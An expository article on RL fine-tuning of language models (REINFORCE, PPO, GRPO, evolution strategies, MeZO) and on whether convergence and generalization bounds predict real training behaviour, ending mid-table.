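# When convergence and generalization bounds say something real about language model fine-tuning

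## How reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model, and what a guarantee about it states

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then fine-tune it by training it further for a narrower purpose. One way to fine-tune is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-graded responses more probable. When the scorer is a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs unit tests, the score is called a verifiable reward, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR is now a common last stage of training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)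 says that Mellum 2's developers chose it because responses to every prompt in their corpus could be checked automatically.

Theorists have proved two broad kinds of result about reinforcement learning fine-tuning. A convergence guarantee puts an upper limit on how far training is from some target after a given number of steps. A generalization bound puts an upper limit on how much worse the tuned model does on new prompts than on the prompts it trained on. Both are easy to over-interpret, usually because readers mistake a theorem about one quantity for a theorem about another.

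### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "Find the remainder of 7^100 on division by 5", whose answer is 1. The policy is the current model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The software samples eight responses from the policy, called rollouts, which differ because the sampling is random. A checker then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In this example, two rollouts are correct, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros.

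A reward of 1 means little on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right, so the algorithm converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a response did than the others to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, the +1.73 becomes +1.62. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of formula among the things that affect the estimate, along with a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token gets the advantage of the response it belongs to, including the tokens in a wrong line of algebra when the response still reaches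 the right answer.

For each token, the software computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that would make the token more probable. It multiplies this gradient by the advantage and averages the results over tokens and rollouts. The optimizer then moves the weights slightly in the resulting direction, and the cycle repeats with new rollouts. The DeepSeekMath run drew 64 responses per question rather than eight.

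If all eight rollouts had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) ran into this problem in a small game. Every attempt would have won within the usual limit of 20 moves, so the paper cut the limit to between 4 and 7.

### The objectives behind the step

The step is an attempt to climb a function that nobody can evaluate exactly, the expected reward:

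$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a distribution $\mathcal D$, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\theta$ the weights and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, $J$ is simply the average probability of a correct answer. Computing it would take a sum over all possible responses. The REINFORCE algorithm gets around this by writing the gradient as an average over the policy's own samples:

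$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The baseline $b(x)$ can be any number that does not depend on the sampled response. It leaves the average step unchanged and, if well chosen, reduces the noise. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean reward of the other rollouts, which in the example gives advantages of 6/7 and −2/7. Subtracting the mean of all eight rewards gives 3/4 and −1/4, which are seven eighths as large, so this only rescales the step. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because it affects how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

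Generating rollouts is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

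$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. This is the clipped surrogate, which stops rewarding a change once the ratio has left the interval in the direction that the advantage favours. PPO estimates advantages with a second network, the critic. GRPO drops the critic, uses the group-normalised advantage for $\hat A_{i,t}$, and maximizes

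$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta\,\widehat{D}_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

over groups of $G$ rollouts. The last term is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty holds the policy near a reference model, usually the one that training started from. DeepSeekMath estimates it token by token as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04. PPO implementations for language models usually put the penalty inside the reward, whereas GRPO subtracts it from the objective.

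Few current runs use this formula unchanged. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the KL term because two models would not fit in the memory of the two GPUs available. It also dropped the standard deviation and made the clipping interval asymmetric. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term with a corrected estimator and discards bad responses that the policy has drifted too far from. The algorithm analysed in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also differs from the original, in its reward normalisation, importance ratios and KL penalty. A claim that GRPO converges therefore has to specify which version it covers. Even for the original run, a theorem about clipping has no bearing, because that run made one update per batch, which kept the ratio at 1 and left clipping with no effect.

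Any of these objectives can be used to train all the weights or only a few. LoRA, the standard method for training fewer parameters, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains an addition $BA$ to it, where $B$ and $A$ are matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

### A token or a whole response as one action

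RL theory usually works with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action appends a token to it. The alternative is to treat the entire response as one action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the model sees a prompt, chooses one of the possible responses and receives a reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this formulation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and Ahmadian and colleagues defend it by arguing that only finished responses earn a real reward. Their whole-response method consistently outperformed PPO in tests on human-preference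 data.

Plain REINFORCE gives the same gradient whether the action is a whole response or a single token, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradients differ once the policy has moved away from the one that sampled the data, because the importance ratio of a whole response is the *product* of its token ratios. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2025) shows that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-response one. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$, the product is roughly $1+\sum_t\delta_t$ as long as the $\delta_t$ are small enough. Over 1,000 tokens with every ratio at 1.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. With every ratio at 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.00.

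*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) points out that the arms in the bandit view are astronomically many, and that they are correlated because all responses share the same weights. But bandit theorems often assume a separate adjustable number for each arm, which no language model has.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that two structural assumptions make the token-level formulation an MDP in little more than name. States are just concatenations of past actions, so the environment contributes nothing, and the algorithm spreads one final reward evenly over all tokens, which removes the need to identify which decisions mattered. They call the result a degenerate MDP. In their derivation, they drop the KL term, assume that no ratio reaches the clipping threshold, factor out the shared advantage and separate correct rollouts from wrong ones. The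 remaining objective resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers, with positive weight on correct answers and negative weight on wrong ones.

The experiments used two small models, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On the school-maths benchmark GSM8K, GRPO and the filtered method both raised the smaller model's accuracy from 0.6% to about 65% and the larger model's from 22.7% to about 85%. The two methods were also close on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The GSM8K results are weak evidence, because training on wrong answers alone did about as well there as everything else, so a difference between the methods could hardly have shown up. On Countdown, training on wrong answers alone did much worse than the other methods. The extended comparison used two random seeds.

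The algebra is sound, but it equally supports the conclusion that this kind of supervised fine-tuning is RL. The filtered method resamples from the current policy throughout, and raising the log-probability of correct samples drawn from the current policy is exactly what REINFORCE does with 0/1 rewards and no baseline. The later abstract of *RL in Name Only?* keeps the claim of equivalence, adds Llama-3.2 models, and states that RL more broadly can be a great tool for language models. The narrower point that is useful to a reader of theorems is that a bandit theorem loses little when the reward comes only at the end. ByteDance's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) acknowledges this while using the token-level notation. An agent whose tools return unpredictable results is different because its environment does contribute something.

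### The parts of a guarantee

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a bound that shows all the parts in one line. For rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\left[\forall h:\;R(h)\ge\hat R(h)-\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}\;\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

$R(h)$ is the expected reward of the tuned model $h$ on new prompts, $\hat R(h)$ is its average reward on $m$ training prompts with $n$ rollouts per prompt, and $C(h)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the change to the weights.

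The *assumptions* are that training and new prompts are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the code for describing the change was fixed before the data were drawn. They include nothing about how the model was trained. The convergence theorem of Su and colleagues assumes far more. It lists six conditions, including a smooth objective and a critic that can represent the true values, and also requires a minimum probability for every relevant token. These conditions are sufficient, but a run that violates them may still converge, as Su and colleagues point out.

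A guarantee's meaning depends on its quantifiers and their order. "For every $h$" stands inside the probability, so the bound covers a model that someone picked after looking at the data. If the order were reversed, it would cover only a model fixed beforehand. Huang and colleagues instead prove that for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64 *there exists* a one-prompt problem on which REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, even though the base model already gives the best response a probability of at least one sixth. This holds for any KL strength and any learning rate up to 1/5. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence for REINFORCE, but it does not establish how often such problems occur in practice. Huang and colleagues conjecture that slow convergence persists there.

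The *rate* is how fast the bound shrinks as data or steps increase. Zhu and colleagues' penalty falls as $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. Su and colleagues obtain a rate of $T^{-2/5}$ in the number of steps $T$, so halving their bound takes about 5.7 times as many steps. Abstracts emphasize rates, but the *constants* determine whether the bound excludes anything at a realistic $m$ or $T$, and $C(h)$ can run to millions of bits. The *failure probability* $\delta$ has much less effect. Cutting it from 5% to 0.05% adds 4.6 to the numerator, about as much as seven extra bits of description.

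### Four different promises

| Guarantee | Typical form |
|---|---|
| Convergence to a stationary point | after $T$ steps, $\lVert\nabla J\rVert\le\varepsilon$ |
| Convergence to an optimum | after $T$ steps, $J^\star-J(\theta_T)\le\varepsilon$, where $J^\star$ is the best achievable value |
| Improvement at each step | $J(\theta_{t+1})\ge J(\theta_t)$ for every $t$ |
| Generalization | with probability $1-\delta$, reward on new prompts is at least reward on training prompts minus a stated gap |

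A toy policy with two possible responses, one right and one wrong, is enough to distinguish most of these. A single weight sets the probability $p$ of the right response through a softmax (logistic) formula. Then $J=p$, and its gradient with respect to that weight is $p(1-p)$.

The gradient is about one millionth at both $p=0.000001$ and $p=0.999999$. A model that is almost always wrong can therefore satisfy a small-gradient guarantee just as well as one that is almost always right. Su and colleagues' result is such a stationary-point guarantee. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) makes the general point that, where rewards are sparse, a policy that never reaches a rewarded state has zero gradient and can be arbitrarily bad.

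Suppose training raises $p$ from 30% to 35%, then to 37.5%, then to 38.75%, with each gain half the one before. Every step is an improvement, but $p$ never passes 40%, where the gradient is still 0.24. Steady improvement therefore doesn't guarantee reaching an optimum or even a stationary point. The theorem in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which PPO builds on, guarantees a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, which is also true of a policy that never changes. In Huang and colleagues' less artificial construction, expected reward rises monotonically while the probability of the best response collapses, and the run then stays on a plateau for exponentially many steps.

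The converse fails as well. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a sampled policy gradient on a bandit reaches the optimal arm with probability 1 at *any* constant learning rate, even though the expected reward need not rise at each step, not even on average. (The proof requires that no two arms have the same mean reward. On a maths prompt with a 0/1 checker all correct responses tie, so strictly the theorem does not apply, although its authors believe that the condition can go.)

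One of the four implications does hold under a common assumption. If $J$ is smooth with constant $L$, then $\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\le 2L(J^\star-J)$, so a nearly optimal policy is nearly stationary. Without smoothness, this can fail. For example, if the right answer has probability $e^{-|\theta|}$, the optimum is at $\theta=0$, but the size of the gradient approaches 1 as $\theta$ approaches 0.

Whether a model generalizes is independent of whether training improves it or converges. An untuned base model scores about the same on training prompts as on new ones, so it generalizes well even though its scores may be poor. A model that has memorised the answers to 1,000 training prompts may have improved at every step and reached an optimum with zero gradient, yet still fail on new prompts. Whether the expected reward $J$ measures performance on new prompts depends on what $\mathcal D$ represents.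 It does if every training prompt is a fresh draw from the population. But real runs often cycle through a fixed set of problems, and $J$ is then an average over those problems alone. Samineni and colleagues, for example, went through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems five times. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models tuned with RLVR can generalize poorly even within their own domain.

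## When a bound is informative

A theorem can be correct and carefully read, yet may still be useless to someone deciding how to train a model. Its usefulness depends on four properties that papers tend to conflate. A bound is *valid* if its conclusion follows from its premises. It is *applicable* if those premises hold for the model, data and algorithm at hand. It is *non-vacuous* if its value rules out some outcome that was otherwise possible. It *tracks* performance if its value rises and falls with measured results as the task, model or settings change.

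*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that fine-tuning on an unrelated task should leave a model's safety training nearly untouched if the update points in a random direction in weight space. Among billions of directions, a random one hardly overlaps with the few that safety depends on. The theorem is valid but doesn't apply to real fine-tuning, which the paper shows systematically violates the prediction because its updates aren't random.

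Other bounds apply but rule out no possible result. For example, the classical trust-region bound for a long response allows an error as large as 1,677 on a reward that lies between 0 and 1.

A bound can also rule out most possible values of a quantity without tracking how that quantity differs between models. Suppose a developer scores 200 saved checkpoints on 10,000 fresh prompts to pick the best. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, guarantees with 95% probability that no checkpoint's true accuracy is more than 2.04 percentage points below its score. This bound is excellent, but it is the same for all 200 checkpoints, so it can't show which scores were inflated by chance.

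### Inferences that a bound does not support

Proving that algorithm A is faster than algorithm B requires a lower bound on B's steps that exceeds A's upper bound on the same problem. Papers often compare only the upper bounds and call the algorithm with the smaller one faster. But if A provably needs at most 1,000 steps and B at most 1,000,000, A could still take 900 steps and B only 50. The difference between the bounds may come entirely from how hard someone worked on each proof. Huang and colleagues' lower bound for REINFORCE could help show that another algorithm is faster, but only on the problems they constructed.

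A similar mistake is to read a sufficient condition for stability as a threshold for instability. Gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it converges exactly when the learning rate $\eta$ is between 0 and $2/\lambda$. An analyst who knows only that the curvature $\lambda$ is at most 100 can guarantee convergence for $\eta$ below 0.02. But if $\lambda$ is actually 1, any rate below 2 works. The 0.02 limit comes from the analyst's bound on $\lambda$, and showing that training breaks down above it requires a separate theorem or an experiment.

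Predicting a result is also different from explaining it afterwards. A theorist who already knows that a method works can usually find several assumptions under which it had to work. Someone who makes a prediction commits to a claim, and to what would count against it, before anyone sees the result. Strict chronology matters less than it seems, since a formula derived after an experiment still makes a prediction if nothing in it was adjusted to fit. It matters more that the measurement could have come out differently and that a rival account would have predicted that it would.

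### BRIDGE and the effective horizon

Testing whether a bound tracks anything requires many problems on which it can be computed exactly. Reinforcement learning theorists mostly lacked such problems, because their bounds depend on quantities such as the number of reachable states, which was unknown for many popular benchmarks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, built a dataset called BRIDGE to fix this. It has 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 small gridworlds. For each environment, a program recorded the reward and next state for every action in every state, and the bounds can be calculated from the resulting table. Episodes run for 10 to 200 steps, and some were cut short to keep the table manageable.

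Laidlaw and colleagues then ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million timesteps on each environment. DQN trains a network to estimate the Q-value of each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

The worst-case bound, about $TA^T/2$ timesteps, holds in every deterministic environment with $A$ actions and episodes of length $T$. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the bound is about $10^{25}$ timesteps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. Three earlier bounds are more specific. The covering-length bound is the number of random episodes needed to try every action in every state. The effective planning window replaces $T$ in the exponent with the number of steps ahead whose rewards matter. The UCB bound, $SAT$, where $S$ is the number of states, comes from algorithms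 designed to seek out unfamiliar states.

The new bound grew out of a surprising observation that, in 104 of the 155 environments, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a completely random policy is optimal. This is also true in 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved. Laidlaw and colleagues used this observation to build a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each step, GORP tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random playouts, averages the returns, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. This takes $T^2A^km$ timesteps, which equals $T^2A^{H}$ with $H=k+\log_A m$. The *effective horizon* is the smallest $H$ at which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For the Freeway example, it is at most 10.2, compared with a full horizon of 50.

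Four metrics compare the bounds with practice. Rank correlation measures how well a bound orders the solved environments by difficulty. The median ratio is the typical factor by which the bound differs from the observed number of timesteps. AUROC is the chance that a solved environment has a lower bound than an unsolved one, and guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy is the share of environments that the best single cut-off sorts correctly into solved and unsolved. Each cell gives the result for PPO, then for DQN.

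| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median ratio | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24, 0.15 | 7.2×10¹⁰, 5.5×10¹⁰ | 0.57, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| Covering length | 0.35, 0.27 | 6.3×10⁶, 3.9×10⁶ | 0.78, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.85 |
| Effective planning window | 0.69, 0.58 | 1.1×10⁵, 8.0×10⁴ | 0.78, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| UCB | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.77 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.86, 0.86 |
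| The other algorithm's result | 0.77, 0.77 | 2.3, 2.3 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.99 |

A bound can be close to an algorithm's sample complexity without showing which environments require more samples. The UCB bound is typically within a factor of 20 of PPO's actual sample complexity, but it barely ranks the environments. The planning-window bound ranks them fairly well despite being off by five orders of magnitude. The effective horizon bound is close and also ranks them well, correlating with PPO's sample complexity about as strongly as DQN's sample complexity does.

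The effective-horizon formula is a theorem about GORP, so it gives no formal guarantee about PPO. Similarly, $SAT$ is a theorem about R-MAX, a table-based explorer. Laidlaw and colleagues narrow the gap by analysing variants of GORP that are more like PPO and DQN, but the formula's good predictions in the table are still an empirical result that the proof does not guarantee.

Some of the results are also weaker than they look. PPO solved 61% of the environments and DQN 75%, so always predicting success gives accuracies of 0.61 and 0.75. For DQN, the effective horizon's accuracy of 0.86 is only 0.01 higher than that of two older bounds. The abstract describes the effective horizon as closer to practice across four metrics, but UCB has the better median ratio for both algorithms. The authors also noticed the motivating property in BRIDGE before testing the resulting bound on BRIDGE, so the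 high correlations partly reflect a pattern they had already seen.

In a harder test, Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the gridworlds with reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way without changing the best policy. They then checked whether the effective horizon bound predicted how much training would speed up. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.20 and 0.70 for the older planning-window bound. Bounds that ignore rewards predict no change, and in the median case that was closer to the truth (off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO, against 2.4 for the effective horizon). So the effective horizon predicts something about the effects of interventions, but much less than the headline table suggests. They also report accurate predictions in an experiment that started PPO from pre-trained policies in 82 environments, which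 is closer to the situation with language models, where training always starts from a capable policy.

In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave the BRIDGE environments a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action, and replaced GORP's averages with neural-network regression. The new algorithm, SQIRL, succeeded in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offered a theoretical reason for the original finding: deep RL algorithms approximate a simpler kind of policy, which does badly in just those environments where acting greedily on random play is misleading.

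None of this gives a number for a language model, because computing the effective horizon requires the full table of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already ten billion possible two-token continuations.

Researchers had already run similar tests in supervised learning. Jiang and colleagues, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), trained over 10,000 image classifiers and checked more than 40 measures that theorists had linked to generalization. Several measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with generalization, and measures of how flat the loss is around the solution did best. Dziugaite and colleagues replied in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages hide failures and that a measure should predict generalization in every setting, which none of the measures did.

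### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

Language models have their own case of a bound that practice ignored. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, needs far more memory than running the model does. Zeroth-order methods avoid it by nudging the weights at random and checking whether the loss went up or down. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, adapted one to large models and called it MeZO. It draws a random vector $z$ with one entry per weight, measures the loss $L$ on either side of the current weights $\theta$, and estimates the gradient as

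$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\epsilon z)-L(\theta-\epsilon z)}{2\epsilon}\,z\;\approx\; zz^\top\nabla L(\theta)$$

On average this is right. But with $d$ weights its squared length is about $d$ times that of the true gradient, and nearly all of the excess is noise. The standard analysis of one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\mathbb E[L(\theta_{t+1})]-L(\theta_t)\le-\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\ell\;\mathbb E\lVert\hat g\rVert^2$$

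where $\ell$ is the largest curvature in any direction. If the last term grows by a factor of $d$, the learning rate that guarantees progress shrinks by a factor of $d$, and so does the progress. For a model with 13 billion weights, training should take about 13 billion times as many steps.

Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO for 20,000 steps on the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B, 32 times the 625 steps they used for ordinary fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer. The best variant of MeZO came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks, though it trailed by 14 points on the worst one. MeZO also worked on a model with 66 billion parameters. Adam isn't the plain gradient descent of the theorem, but that difference hardly accounts for a discrepancy of a factor of hundreds of millions.

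What went wrong is visible in the inequality, which charges noise in every direction at the steepest direction's rate. Noise along a direction in which the loss is flat costs nothing. Malladi and colleagues therefore replace $d$ with an effective rank,

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{\lVert H\rVert_{\text{op}}}$$

where $H$ is a ceiling on the matrix of second derivatives near the current weights, the numerator is its total curvature and the denominator its largest. If 100 directions curve equally and the rest are flat, $r$ is 100 whatever the size of the model. Their theorem then puts the slowdown at roughly $r$.

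The theorem is valid and corrects a real mistake, but it explains why MeZO works only if $r$ is small, and nobody measured $r$. Malladi and colleagues judged that measuring it would take too much computation for a large model. They instead cited studies of other networks in which a few directions hold most of the curvature. They also cited *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which found that fine-tuning confined to a low-dimensional subspace can work as well as fine-tuning everything. Without a value for $r$, the theorem gives no predicted slowdown to compare with the observed factor of 32. The ceiling must also hold over a neighbourhood whose radius grows with $d$, which is a strong assumption. Malladi and colleagues could still test one consequence of the theorem. If the number of weights doesn't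 matter, LoRA should converge no faster than full fine-tuning, and they found that the two converged at similar rates.

Evolution strategies (ES) made the puzzle harder. An ES step creates $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise to all the weights of each, scores every copy, and moves the original by the average of the noise vectors, weighted by how far each copy's score is above or below the mean. Earlier work had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 copies for models of up to 8 billion. On Countdown, ES raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO reached 55.1% and GRPO at best 54.2%. The margin over GRPO may partly reflect the setup, since Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the two methods much closer on the same task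 with a newer model (78.6% and 74.5%). Qiu and colleagues left open why such a small population is enough.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, proposed that few directions curve and that their number doesn't grow with the model. They said the proposal would fail if larger models needed more random nudges before one of them improved the score. Across Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks, larger models did not need more. The benefit of extra nudges levelled off at around 30 to 40 at every size, and this consistency across sizes supports the proposal. The levelling off alone proves little, since the best of $N$ draws from almost any distribution behaves that way, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Like Malladi and colleagues, they did not measure the curvature itself.

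Their test may also have measured the wrong thing. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, counted how many of the noisy copies actually beat the original during training. On Sudoku and Countdown the share falls to about zero partway through, and the original keeps improving regardless. Finding a better copy can't be what drives progress if there are none to find. Dailey and colleagues model the gain from one step as

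$$\mathbb E[\Delta R]\approx\frac{\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(Q^2)+\sigma_\xi^2/\sigma^2}}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(Q)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ the step size, $\sigma$ the size of the added noise, $Q$ the curvature and $\sigma_\xi$ the random variation in the score. Curvature lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss, so the remaining differences still point uphill.

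The population size appears only in the last term, so more copies should help until that penalty is negligible and then stop helping, while the length of the step keeps shrinking as $1/\sqrt N$. Dailey and colleagues measured both effects on a 7-billion-parameter model learning Sudoku and on a small image classifier, and both matched the predictions. On Sudoku, the gain levelled off near 30 copies. The formula predicts the shape of the curve but not that number, which depends on $\operatorname{tr}(Q)$, the same total curvature that nobody had measured in 2023.

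Hoy and colleagues predict that if nearly all of an ES step is a random walk, the squared distance the weights move in $T$ steps should be $\alpha^2Td/N$, a formula with no fitted parameters. They used $\alpha=0.00075$, $N=30$ and a model with $d$ of about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 steps, and they measured 87.28. After 400 steps it gives 173.2, and they measured 173.00. GRPO moved the weights a distance of 1.84 over the same sequence of tasks.

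This close match is a weaker test than it looks. The derivation by Dailey and colleagues shows that normalising the scores fixes the length of each step almost regardless of what the scores are. A run with meaningless rewards would travel about as far, so the match has little to do with how well the model learns. It does show that the steps don't cancel one another, as they would if most directions curved strongly, and this fits the low-rank picture.

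*Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to argue that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" for large models. It proves that random perturbations in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the useful direction and that the perpendicular movement accumulates. Both results agree with what Hoy and colleagues measured on models that ES had trained successfully, so the conclusion also requires that perpendicular movement does harm, which it sometimes does. Over four tasks in sequence, Hoy and colleagues' model lost 3.7 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU with ES and none with GRPO.

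*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) questions whether the population size of 30 has much to do with curvature. MeZO needs only one pair of perturbations because its loss is finely graded, whereas right-or-wrong rewards often produce ties. The paper also argues that normalisation makes small populations worse. With two copies, the normalised scores are always +1 and −1, however little the raw scores differ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pretraining needs large populations. This is consistent with Malladi and colleagues' assumption that the model is already trained, but classical theory would also predict it.

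### What a vacuous bound can still do

Theorists reasonably defend vacuous bounds by pointing out that each inequality in a proof can loosen the result, so the final number can be useless even when the bound contains the right terms. BRIDGE supports this, since a bound that was off by a factor of 100,000 ordered environments far better than one that was off by a factor of 20. A term in a bound can also identify something worth controlling. The bound in the trust-region theorem depends on the distance between successive policies, and PPO grew out of attempts to limit that distance. The penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the distance from a prior fixed in advance.

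But a successful algorithm is poor evidence for the theorem that inspired it. Clipping had no effect in the original GRPO run, so the run's success doesn't support any theory of clipping. Supporting a theorem takes experiments that vary the quantity it names, hold everything else fixed, and find that performance changes as the theorem predicts. Dailey and colleagues did this for the size of the noise. Their model implies that an intermediate value works best, and on Sudoku a noise scale of 0.001 beat both 0.0001 and 0.00025, even though the smaller scales produced more copies that improved on the original. Because this result is counterintuitive, it is better evidence than confirmation of a setting everyone would have tried anyway.

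The algorithm must also beat a good rival given the same resources. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) comes close to providing the evidence needed. It analyses EGGROLL, an efficient form of ES that uses low-rank noise, and proposes a new estimator that scores one noisy copy of the model per direction instead of two. In 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters and matched training time, the new estimator improved on EGGROLL in 11 and was significantly worse in none. This is good evidence for the estimator but weaker evidence for the analysis, because the estimator relies on a leave-one-out baseline much like the one Ahmadian and colleagues had already used for REINFORCE, and someone could have tried it without any theorem. A better test of the analysis would check its numerical prediction. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that rank-one noise adds 0.098% to the sampling variance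 at a matrix width of 4,096, and that this excess is inversely proportional to the width. At a width of 64 it should be about 6%, which is large enough to look for.

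## Convergence proofs for clipped policy updates

Clipping makes convergence harder to prove because the objective is not differentiable at the clipping thresholds, and individual tokens stop and resume contributing to the gradient as the policy changes. Two papers from 2026 prove convergence with clipping included. Their theorems are valid, but language model training violates several of their assumptions, and with realistic numbers their bounds are too loose to rule out any outcome.

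### What clipping does to the gradient

For a single token, the unclipped objective is the importance ratio times the advantage, $\rho\hat A$, and its gradient is $\rho\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The clipped version is constant once the ratio leaves the interval, so its gradient there is zero. PPO takes the smaller of the two, and the advantage's sign determines which one that is. With an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 and advantages of +1 and −1, the cases are:

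| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped value | Clipped value | Multiplier on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ |
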